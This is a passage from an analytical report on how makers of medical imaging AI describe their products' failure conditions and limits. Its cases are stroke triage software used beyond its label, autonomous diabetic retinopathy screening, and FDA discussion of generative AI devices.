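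The software can't calculate sensitivity unless patients with negative results also have echocardiograms, and most of them probably wouldn't.

### How to write a usable limitation

"Performance may vary with imaging equipment" is accurate for most classifiers and of little help to anybody. The results that Blum and colleagues obtained for a commercial mammography product in Switzerland allow a much better entry:

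| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | Screening mammograms from Philips machines |
| Measured effect | At a threshold of 23 out of 100, the software flagged 23 of 35 cancers (65.7%; 95% interval 47.8% to 80.9%). Sensitivity on Siemens machines was 90.5%. |
| Evidence | Blum and colleagues (2026): two years of Swiss screening, counting cancers found at screening or within a year |
| How to recognise it | The image file names the machine's manufacturer. The software should read this and display a notice beside the score. |
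| What to do | Do not use a low score to reassure yourself or to skip a reading. Two radiologists should read these mammograms without relying on the software. |

Without the comparison, a reader wouldn't know whether the software did better on other machines. A separate threshold for Philips machines improved the result, but the researchers chose it using the same 35 cancers, so the improvement isn't good enough evidence to remove the warning.

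The evidence line lets a hospital judge whether the result applies to its own patients. It also makes the entry easier to update. If the manufacturer retrains the software on more Philips images and tests it on 200 new cancers, it can replace the old figure without changing the format.

Many entries will be difficult to write because the user can't recognise the condition in time. The head CT tool in the slides by Flanders, for example, caught 86.2% of acute bleeds but only 45.5% of subacute ones, which are typically several days old. A radiologist can't set aside the patients with subacute bleeds for extra care, because nobody knows who they are until the scans are read.

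The solution is to use something staff can see beforehand, such as outpatient status, which a scheduling system already records. The same tool caught only 72.2% of bleeds in outpatients, who more often had subtle ones. The entry could therefore state that a negative result should not make an outpatient scan wait longer, and that the missed bleeds are likely to be subacute. Flanders gives percentages without case counts, so the manufacturer would have to add the counts and intervals.

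Sometimes there will be no visible sign that a classifier is likely to fail, as with the obvious fracture that the hip detector missed. The only practical advice then is to have someone check every negative result.

*REFINE*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical foundation models, which are newer and more general, gives similar advice. It recommends that researchers sort errors into types, give examples and report how often each type occurs. It also recommends stating explicitly when clinicians should not use the model, such as for unsupported patient groups or types of scan.

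### What manufacturers disclose in public

The number of devices that need this kind of documentation is growing quickly. According to Flanders's April 2026 slides, the FDA cleared its first AI imaging device 28 years ago and has cleared 1,451 in total. Gichoya's slides for the same workshop give a total of 1,357 as of December 2025. The totals probably differ because they were counted on different dates.

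The public summaries of US AI devices contain very little about the models. Summaries of 1,012 devices authorised up to December 2024 scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 on a scale covering each model's development and performance. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA published principles of good practice in 2021.

Information about patients is especially scarce. Gichoya's slides, published with Flanders's, cite an audit of 692 devices in which 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, 81.6% did not report patients' ages, and 99.1% gave no socioeconomic data. Readers of most of these devices' public summaries therefore could not check for the age gaps that researchers found in chest X-ray models.

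Basic accuracy figures are often missing too. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the public documents for every AI device on the FDA's list up to August 2024. According to RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, there were 903 devices, and their summaries typically lacked sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. These figures don't show that poor documentation led to the recalls, since a thoroughly documented device can still be faulty.

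These audits agree partly because they cover many of the same devices. They also measure only what is public. A manufacturer may have given subgroup results to the FDA in confidence, or included them in the instructions it sends to customers. A missing figure could mean that the company never ran the test or that it didn't publish the result.

Public information about European products was also limited in early 2023. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looked for public information on 14 radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class. They asked 55 questions about each product and gave one point for a full answer, half a point for a partial answer and nothing for none. The median score was 29.1%.

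Vara, which separates out normal mammograms in breast screening, was the best-documented product, with a score of 60.9%. SenseCare Lung Pro, which looks for lung nodules and pneumonia on CT scans, scored lowest, at 6.4%. The three lowest-scoring products were among the four without an eligible scientific paper.

The companies were much better at describing what their products do than where they might fail:

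| Information | Products with at least a partial answer, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Type of input image | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Settings where the product suits or lacks testing | 6 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Results by demographic group | 5 |
| Comparison between hospitals | 4 |
| Patient groups where the product suits or lacks testing | 4 |
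| Machines used to collect the training data | 2 |
| Potential harm from errors | 1 |
| How the company monitors for bias | 0 |

Fehr and colleagues also checked EUDAMED, the European Union's database of medical devices. Only four of the 14 products were in it, and only one had an entry in the critical warnings field. The warning said that the product should not be used on its own and that a qualified professional should make the final diagnosis, but it did not specify which diagnoses to check most carefully.

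Readers should treat the exact scores with some caution. The researchers spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website, and they left out paywalled papers and papers with no author from the company. One person did all the scoring. Every question carried the same weight, so a statement about data protection could add as much to a product's score as its accuracy results. A hospital choosing between two products should compare the individual answers and ignore the ranking.

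### Why manufacturers want to disclose less

Eglovitch (2025), in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, reports that the two main US associations of device manufacturers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked the FDA to comprehensively revise its draft. AdvaMed argued that a single set of expectations would overburden simpler, lower-risk products. Both associations wanted the guidance to focus on deep neural networks and leave simpler methods, such as decision trees, to the FDA's existing software guidance.

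This is reasonable for a simple risk calculator, but it wouldn't exempt most imaging classifiers, which use deep neural networks.

The associations also complained of duplication, and they have a point about the paperwork. Existing FDA documents cover labelling, software testing, cybersecurity and monitoring, and a company may have to provide the same information in several places. But the audits suggest that the existing guidance hasn't led companies to publish much about their models, so removing the new labelling recommendations would probably leave buyers no better informed.

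By contrast, the American Medical Association welcomed the draft's recommendations on transparency and urged the FDA to finish it, and the American College of Radiology wanted the draft to say more about monitoring devices after sale, which it encourages but doesn't require.

There may also be a commercial reason, although the associations don't give it in the comments that Eglovitch quotes. A company that tests its product on six types of scanner and publishes one bad result looks worse than a rival that tested on one type and published an average. Requiring the same subgroup tables from every company would remove much of this disadvantage, which a voluntary model card can't do. Buyers who treat every empty row as a good result make the problem worse.

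The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) asked the FDA to clarify what it expects from devices built on another company's general-purpose foundation model. The manufacturer of such a device might not know which hospitals, scanners or patients were in the model's training data. It could still test the finished device on each group and publish the results, which would be more useful to a radiologist than the training records.

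The FDA has begun to separately consider devices that use generative AI, the kind of model that produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. The paper is not draft guidance and places no new disclosure duties on manufacturers.

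## Stroke triage software used beyond its label

Stating a limit in the labelling doesn't always change what clinicians do. In 2022, the FDA warned hospitals about this problem with software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. The FDA had authorised the software only to get urgent scans seen sooner, but some clinicians apparently didn't know this.

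Doctors can treat such a blockage with thrombectomy, in which they pass a device through an artery, usually from the groin, to remove the clot. Speed matters because, by one estimate the FDA has cited, each minute saved gives the patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life.

### From scan to alert

Hospitals look for a blockage with a CT angiogram, a CT scan that uses contrast dye to make the arteries visible. Innolitics' *ContaCT* reproduces the FDA's 2018 decision summary for the first triage software of this kind, which its maker, Viz.ai, later renamed Viz LVO. A copy of each scan goes to a server, where the software checks that the image is usable, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If the length is below 60 mm, the software alerts a specialist, who can preview the images on a phone. The original scan stays in the radiologist's queue.

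Viz.ai tested the software on 300 scans from two US sites, about half of which showed a blockage. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. The company also compared notification times for 44 patients whose blockages the software had detected. On average, the alert arrived 7.3 minutes after the scan, and the radiologist's call to the specialist came after 58.7 minutes. The comparison left out patients whose blockages the software missed, and the software saves those patients no time.

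### What the US rule requires

The rule for triage software is 21 CFR 892.2080. Under the current eCFR text, the software runs in parallel with ordinary care, which "remains the default option for all cases". The labelling must describe the patients, the users and their training, the compatible scanners and the test results, including how much sooner clinicians see the urgent images. Like the labelling of other imaging software, it must also cover possible failures, such as those caused by poor image quality. The rule sets no maximum time for reading a scan that the software hasn't flagged.

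The 2018 summary shows how little a manufacturer could write about failure and still have the FDA judge its labelling sufficient. The entry under that requirement tells users that the output is not for diagnosis, that the phone images are compressed, that specialists must look at the full images, and that the software can't replace a full evaluation of the patient. This is sensible advice, but none of it describes a situation in which the software fails.

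The FDA also foresaw the misuse. Its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that added the rule to the federal code, lists five risks, including that clinicians would use the alerts for primary interpretation or to help with diagnosis. The order relies on testing and labelling to address every risk.

In 2018 the FDA reasoned that a missed blockage carried no extra risk, because a radiologist would still read the scan as usual. That is true only if the software doesn't change how people work. But the FDA also listed the risk that alerts could push other patients' scans further down the queue. A patient whose blockage the software missed could then wait longer than they would have without it.

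### The FDA's letter

FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, warns that misuse of the software could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It cites information from real-world use suggesting that clinicians might not know the software is only for prioritising scans. It gives no number of cases, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

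In its letter, the FDA told clinicians never to use the software in place of a reading by an imaging physician, and to remember that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage. It also told them to find out which arteries their product was designed and tested to check, because the product might not cover every artery. The FDA didn't name the arteries and referred readers to the labelling or the manufacturer.

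Viz LVO's indications for use would not have answered that question. They named no arteries until October 2022, when the FDA cleared a revision that Innolitics' *Viz LVO ContaCT* reproduces. The algorithm was unchanged, and the company acknowledged that the same limits applied to the earlier version. A rival, iSchemaView, had applied to revise its Rapid LVO product 17 days after the FDA's letter. The product's new text, which appears in Innolitics' *Rapid LVO*, defines the arteries more precisely and includes a caution that the product is not for diagnostic decisions.

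### Blockages in other arteries

Viz LVO covers the end of the internal carotid artery, which carries blood up the neck to the brain, and the first segment (M1) of the middle cerebral artery. Rapid LVO covers mostly the same arteries, as does the US triage product from Brainomix, according to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*. Doctors also remove clots from arteries outside these areas.

Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, studied 970 patients who had a thrombectomy in Gothenburg, Sweden. The site of the blockage was on record for 911 of them:

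| Site of the blockage | Patients | Share | In the scope of the three US products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal carotid artery | 241 | 26% | Yes, at its upper end |
| Middle cerebral artery, M1 | 331 | 36% | Yes |
| Middle cerebral artery, M2 | 232 | 25% | No |
| M3 or anterior arteries | 34 | 4% | No |
| Arteries at the back of the brain | 73 | 8% | No |

Of the 911 patients, 339 (37%) had a treatable blockage that these products weren't meant to find. The share will differ at hospitals that treat fewer M2 blockages. But a doctor who thinks of the software as a detector of treatable strokes could be wrong about a large group of patients, even if the software made no mistakes within its scope.

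Newer products check more arteries. iSchemaView's Rapid CTA 360, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, checks M1 to M3 and arteries at the front and back of the brain. According to Innolitics' *Rapid CTA 360*, the software had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 89.0% on 403 scans. Rapid LVO had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98% on a different set of 217 scans, so the wider search may bring more false alarms. Rapid CTA 360 is still only for triage. A hospital that switches to it from Rapid LVO also has to tell its staff that the absence of an alert now applies to more arteries.

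### How an unflagged scan becomes a negative result

If a specialist gets no alert on their phone, they can't tell from that alone whether the patient has no blockage. The software may have missed a blockage, or the blockage may be in an artery it doesn't check. The software may also have rejected the scan, for instance because slices were missing or metal in the brain had distorted the image, or the scan may never have reached the server.

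The notification times in Viz.ai's test suggest that this may be the only information the specialist has for much of the first hour. The whole team may also be able to see the software's output. At the hospital studied in *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (2023), radiologists, neurologists and thrombectomy specialists could all open it in the image archive or on their phones.

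With experience, people then come to trust the absence of an alert. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned for a suspected stroke have a blockage within the software's scope. With the sensitivity and specificity from Viz.ai's test, the software would flag 88 of them and miss 12. It would also leave about 806 of the other 900 patients unflagged. A clinician who assumed that every unflagged patient had no such blockage would be right about 98.5% of the time and might go months without seeing a counterexample, but would overlook about one blockage in eight.

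Time pressure makes the shortcut more tempting. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient with little time. In the Gothenburg region, the ambulance crew waits for 20 minutes after reaching the scanner at a smaller hospital, in case the patient must go on to the main stroke centre. Radiologists there report directly to the neurologist as the scans come in. If a hospital had a similar ambulance rule but its scans were read more slowly, the crew might leave before anyone noticed a blockage that the software had missed.

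### How many blockages the software misses

*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) pooled 11 studies of several products, with 10,937 patients in total. Sensitivity was 87% (95% interval, 76% to 93%) and specificity was 95%. The pooled sensitivity is close to Viz.ai's original figure, but results varied so much between studies that a hospital can't assume it will see the same sensitivity locally. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of only 50 patients in which products from Aidoc and RapidAI missed 22% and 26% of blockages, respectively.

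*AI‐based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, a poster by Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues, comes closest to showing the harm misuse could cause. The researchers ran Brainomix's software on old scans from 95 consecutive patients whom five small hospitals had referred for thrombectomy. It detected a blockage in 77. If doctors had treated the other 18 scans as negative, those patients might have been referred late or not at all. The study put no patient at risk, because the researchers ran the software afterwards.

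Buying another product might not help much. In *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (2026), the two products missed nine blockages each, six of them the same. At least three of those six were in M2. Likely reasons for the misses included very short blockages and blood reaching the artery beyond the clot by another route, which made that part of the artery still look well filled on the scan.

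The software can also report blockages that aren't there. *Anatomy- and Time-Based Post-Processing with CT Perfusion-Derived Time–Vessel Maps* (2026) reports that automated detectors can make this error when the scanner takes the image late, after dye has reached the veins. This would be a good entry in a statement of limits, because a radiologist can recognise a late scan.

### Faster treatment, for the patients it finds

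The evidence that stroke software speeds up treatment is fairly strong. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients* reports a randomised trial at four stroke centres in which the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes. Patients' functioning after 90 days did not differ significantly. The software also included secure messaging for the whole team, so the trial can't show how much of the time saved came from detecting blockages and how much from better communication.

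After adjustment for differences between patients, the median time from the first CT scan to the start of thrombectomy in Gothenburg fell from 47 minutes to 35 by the second year after the software was introduced. Most of the gain was at smaller hospitals, where the time fell from 120 minutes to 99. Karlsson and colleagues found no significant change in patients' outcomes. Their before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, although they report no other major change to the stroke workflow in that period. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* (2025) pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and also found shorter times.

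A saving of 10 or 12 minutes could be worthwhile without showing up clearly in disability scores, so these results don't prove that the software has no effect on health. More seriously, such studies can miss the harm from misuse. The Gothenburg study included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it would have left out anyone who missed the procedure because a doctor took an unflagged scan as normal. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, because it compared 84 treated patients from before the software arrived with 138 from afterwards.

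A rough calculation shows how much delay from misuse would cancel the benefit. If 100 patients with blockages get treatment an average of 11.2 minutes sooner, they save 1,120 minutes in total. If the software misses 12 of the 100, an average extra delay of about 93 minutes for those 12 would wipe out the saving. This assumes that every minute matters equally and that the trial's average doesn't already include such delays. A patient who misses thrombectomy altogether would lose far more than 93 minutes.

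Hospitals can get the benefit without the misuse, because the time savings come from acting quickly on alerts and sharing images, not from ignoring unflagged scans. The software is probably worth having at a hospital that reads every stroke scan promptly, but it could easily do more harm than good at one where unflagged scans wait for hours.

### Four ways to prevent the misuse

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the manual, but that has not worked well here. The 2018 labelling told clinicians not to rely on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis, and four years later the FDA had to remind them. A more specific warning might work better, such as "This version checks only two arteries, and in testing it missed about one in eight blockages there." Even so, a neurologist on call at night is unlikely to look it up.

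Wording on the screen is harder to overlook. The 2022 revision of Viz LVO added a description of the software's limits to its phone app. Viz.ai's tests confirmed that the text appeared as intended, but the regulatory application included no data on whether it changed anyone's behaviour. A warning attached to an alert also doesn't appear in the dangerous case, when there is no alert. The app could instead list every stroke scan with a status such as "not yet read by a radiologist" or "rejected: missing slices". It should avoid "no blockage found", which would present the absence of an alert as a negative result, an interpretation the label rules out.

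Training can explain all this, and US labelling must describe the training users need. In Gothenburg, staff had on-site sessions and online courses when the software arrived. But people forget, new staff join, and on-call teams at the smaller hospitals may be less experienced at night and on weekends. Staff also need retraining whenever a new version covers different arteries.

A fixed deadline for reading scans doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The hospital could require a radiologist to read every stroke CT angiogram within, say, 15 minutes, whether or not the software flags it, and automatically call a second radiologist if the deadline passes. This would be expensive at hospitals with few radiologists on duty at night, and reordering the queue would save less time. Gothenburg's experience suggests that the software can still save time where radiologists read scans immediately. A deadline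 can't guarantee a careful reading, and a radiologist who knows there was no alert may look less closely.

Of the four, the deadline should come first because it protects the patient even when a clinician has misunderstood the software. It is also easy to check, because a hospital can record the time from scan to reading separately for flagged and unflagged patients, starting before it switches the alerts on. If unflagged scans then start taking longer to be read, the software is no longer running in parallel with ordinary care, even if its label describes it that way.

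## Diabetic eye screening without a clinician reading each image

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. A primary care clinic acts on the result without a specialist looking at the images, whereas with stroke triage software a radiologist is supposed to read every scan. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

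Screening without a specialist could reach the many patients who never see one. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations on the recommended schedule, although early treatment works best. A test at the clinic that already treats their diabetes could save many patients a separate appointment.

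### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After the IDx-DR software gave a result, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs, and also took a scan that shows swelling in the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. Their majority grade was the reference standard for "more than mild" retinopathy, the point at which US guidelines recommend considering treatment.

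The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked so that the company couldn't alter it. Eight people did not complete the procedures and 40 had no completed grade from the reading centre. These are the results for the other 852:

| IDx-DR's output | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
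| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

Among the 819 patients who got a result, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases of disease, and the model corrects the specificity figure for this. Images were usable for 96.1% of patients.

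The software detected every patient with the more severe grades of retinopathy but missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because the laboratory test's experts judged disease from the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame didn't count as a miss. The trial's novice operators also took poorer photographs than professionals would. The 97% is therefore not a reliable guide to the software's sensitivity in a primary care clinic.

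A specialist would not necessarily do better than the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading scale. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the lack of a human check may be less of a loss than it seems.

### How the label replaces a reviewer

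A specialist looking at a retinal photograph can notice problems that have nothing to do with grading retinopathy. IDx-DR's labelling has to deal with those problems in advance. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which includes the main rules:

| What a specialist could do | What the label provides |
|---|---|
| Notice that a patient needs a different examination | Use only for adults with diabetes, no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
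| Allow for an unfamiliar camera | One permitted camera, the Topcon NW400 |
| Ask for a better photograph | Instructions for the operator, and no result if the images fail an automatic check |
| Spot another eye disease | Warnings that the software looks only for diabetic retinopathy |
| Decide what happens next | Refer after a positive result; retest or refer after no result; test again later after a negative one |

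The software can reject a blurred photograph, but staff must exclude patients for whom it is unsuitable. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. The FDA says the software is labelled for patients without visual symptoms, but the formal indications for use don't mention symptoms. An assistant who had read only the indications might screen a patient with blurred vision, who needs to see an eye doctor whatever the result.

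The strict camera rule is justified because scanner changes can worsen an installed classifier's performance. When the manufacturer wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The rule's drawback is that a clinic with any other camera can't use the software.

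Operator skill seems to have a limited effect on the results, at least for patients who are easy to photograph. In a separate test, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two cameras, and for 23 of them the software gave the same result every time. The FDA's rule for this type of device also requires a training programme and evidence of how well it works.

The software was not meant to find glaucoma. In the trial, it flagged only five of the 11 patients who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of the disease. A patient who hears that the eye test was negative could easily assume that it checked for everything, so the label tells people with diabetes to have separate glaucoma checks.

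The arrangement is weakest after a missed case. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening would probably catch it, and that some patients would also see an eye doctor for their yearly examination. But the device exists because so many patients skip that examination. A negative result comes with advice to rescreen in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. A clinic that doesn't send reminders removes much of the protection the FDA was counting on.

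### When the software refuses to answer

Before it looks for disease, IDx-DR checks each photograph's focus, colour balance and exposure, and how much of the retina is visible. If the images fail, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and can try up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, the software gives no result and the patient needs to see an eye doctor.

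Withholding a result when a photograph is blurred is a safety measure, because blur can hide the tiny early signs of retinopathy. If the software had to give a result, it could easily classify a diseased eye as healthy, and nobody would look at the picture again. A failed photograph may also indicate another eye problem, such as a cataract, which makes the retina hard to photograph. Of the 33 patients who got no result in the trial, 10 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who got one. The FDA's summary gives the number without a result as 38 in some places, but the number with the disease is still ten.

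The 4% refusal rate depends heavily on the eye drops. Of the patients who eventually got a result, about 65% got it on the first attempt and 24% only after drops. Without the drops, about 27% of the trial's patients would have had no result. A busy clinic may not follow the whole procedure, so a statement of limits should give the refusal rate at each stage.

The documentation should also show which patients the software gives no result for. Of the 73 patients left out of the main analysis, 48% had cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although a simple test comparing those two shares would find one. The 73 include the 40 without a completed reading-centre grade, so not all of them were left out because the software gave no result,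 and the published figures can't show whether that happened more often for Black patients.

### How refusals raise the reported sensitivity

Studies usually calculate sensitivity only from patients for whom the software gave a result. In a hypothetical clinic, 200 patients have retinopathy. The software gets clear photographs of 160 of them and detects the disease in 140. It declines to grade the other 40 because their photographs are blurred, and if it had to grade them, it would detect the disease in only 20. In this example, a specialist finds the disease in every ungraded patient who attends a follow-up examination.

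| What the software and patients do | Reported sensitivity | Patients found | Share of all 200 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software answers on every image | 80% | 160 | 80% |
| Software refuses blurred images; no refused patient attends | 87.5% | 140 | 70% |
| Software refuses; half attend | 87.5% | 160 | 80% |
| Software refuses; all attend | 87.5% | 180 | 90% |

Refusing to grade blurred photographs raises the reported sensitivity from 80% to 87.5%, even when the clinic finds fewer patients with disease. In this example, refusal helps the clinic find more disease only if more than half of the refused patients attend. In general, the share who attend must exceed the sensitivity the software would have had on the refused images. At the break-even point, refusal still has the advantage that nobody with a blurred photograph goes home with a false negative.

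The same calculation changes the IDx-DR result only a little. If none of the ten patients with retinopathy whose images the system did not grade had seen a specialist, screening would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83.2%, which is below the trial's 85% target. If all ten had seen a specialist who found the disease, screening would have found 183, or 88.0%. A developer should publish both figures next to the usual one. The two figures would differ much more at a clinic with many bad photographs.

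### Google's system in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software for the same disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the reply typically took another week or two. The software could give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

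Google's software gave no result for more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's 2020 report on the project. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, sometimes without success. The software also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

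The nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. They had some reason to be, since 23 of the 33 patients refused in the American trial had mild retinopathy at most. But the other ten had more serious disease, and the nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs. Beede and colleagues found that most felt able to recognise retinopathy but didn't know how to judge its severity. Some had hoped to use the software's results to persuade doctors who tended to dismiss their readings, but a rejected photograph gave them no result to show.

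The Thai rejection rate is much higher than IDx-DR's 4%, but the two can't be compared fairly because the Thai figure counts images, while the 4% counts patients after as many as six attempts and eye drops. Imaging also failed on the first attempt for more than a third of the American patients, even with trained operators and the support of a clinical trial. Each product also has its own quality standard, so some of the difference may come from how strict those standards are.

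Clinics could send the rejected photograph to a specialist instead of sending the patient. The Thai clinics could already do this by email. The specialist would be able to read some of the photographs, and only the remaining patients would have to travel.

In a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the software gave 7,651 patients an immediate result between December 2018 and March 2020, and regional retina specialists then read each image again as a safety measure. Accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. The study reports that 31.5% of patients needed referral, but that figure combines retinopathy, swelling, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A clinic planning to use the software would want the ungradable images counted separately, because better lighting or training might reduce them. A 2022 comment on the study, *Artificial Intelligence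 Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, warned that slow internet connections and problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

### Wider use and newer products

IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The review adds that the manufacturer accepts legal liability for the software's results by contract, which is unusual. This liability gives the company a good reason to reject doubtful images, but it could also make the company too cautious, because the patient and the clinic bear most of the burden of an unnecessary referral.

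Other companies now make autonomous products. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested one, AEYE-DS, in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in total. Like the IDx-DR trial, these studies compared the software with experts at a reading centre, and some of the authors work for the manufacturer.

Trials like these are the right way to measure accuracy, but they provide little information about what happens to patients afterwards. The most useful real-world figure would be the share of refused patients who later have their eyes examined, because the benefit of refusing depends on it. Any clinic with the software could calculate this share from its referral records.

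### Why generative devices are harder to document

IDx-DR has three possible outputs, and a patient either has more than mild retinopathy or doesn't. That makes six possible combinations, and the trial counted all of them. Generative AI has no fixed set of outputs, so its possible mistakes are much harder to list.

Even a simple written report that marks 20 findings as present, absent or uncertain has about 3.5 billion possible versions, too many to test. A developer could still test each finding separately, as with an ordinary classifier. Free text is harder to test because the software might refer to an earlier scan that never happened or recommend a treatment that nobody thought to test for. Its answer can also change when a user rephrases the question or repeats it. An honest statement of the device's limits can list known failures, but it has to make clear that the list is incomplete.

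The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's view that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing. The paper suggests grading each function by what it does and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of activity:

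| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A heart-disease risk score |
| Directs someone towards an action | Advice to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Not specified |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The consequences range from limited to severe. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising a patient on an insulin dose carries a lot, although both only provide information. Starting stroke treatment autonomously is riskier than prescribing antibiotics. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't move a product to a lower level.

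The paper doesn't cover IDx-DR because it isn't generative, but the system shows that "autonomous" has two meanings. IDx-DR is autonomous in the sense that no clinician reads the image. On the FDA's grid, though, it would probably count as directing action rather than acting on its own, because people still have to carry out its instruction to refer or rescreen the patient.

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, instead of trying to test every output. Developers would first test the finished product on a range of skills, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and admitting uncertainty. They would then confirm its performance with real or realistic cases, which might range from old patient records to a prospective trial.

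Admitting uncertainty is the closest equivalent to IDx-DR's image check, but it is much harder to build because a confident false sentence can look just like a true one, while software can measure blur before it looks for disease. The FDA would also count too many refusals as a failure, and sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. The unnecessary trips that patients made in Thailand were presumably a similar harm.

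Another option is to limit what the generative part can do. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, as holding a conversation with the patient while following a fixed protocol for its decisions. Its developer can list the protocol's possible decisions, but not every possible conversation.

### Responses to the FDA's paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part grid but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that different companies place similar products the same way. The Chamber also dislikes general "competency" as a concept and wants tests of specific tasks that identify where a product works reliably, where it doesn't and what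 remains uncertain. Such tests would describe a product's limits much better than an overall exam score.

The Chamber objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default, while the FDA is concerned that patients can't check the output. Eye screening suggests the Chamber is partly right, because a clinic assistant may be no better than the patient at checking a retinal photograph. The risk depends on whether anyone who sees the result can recognise a mistake in time.

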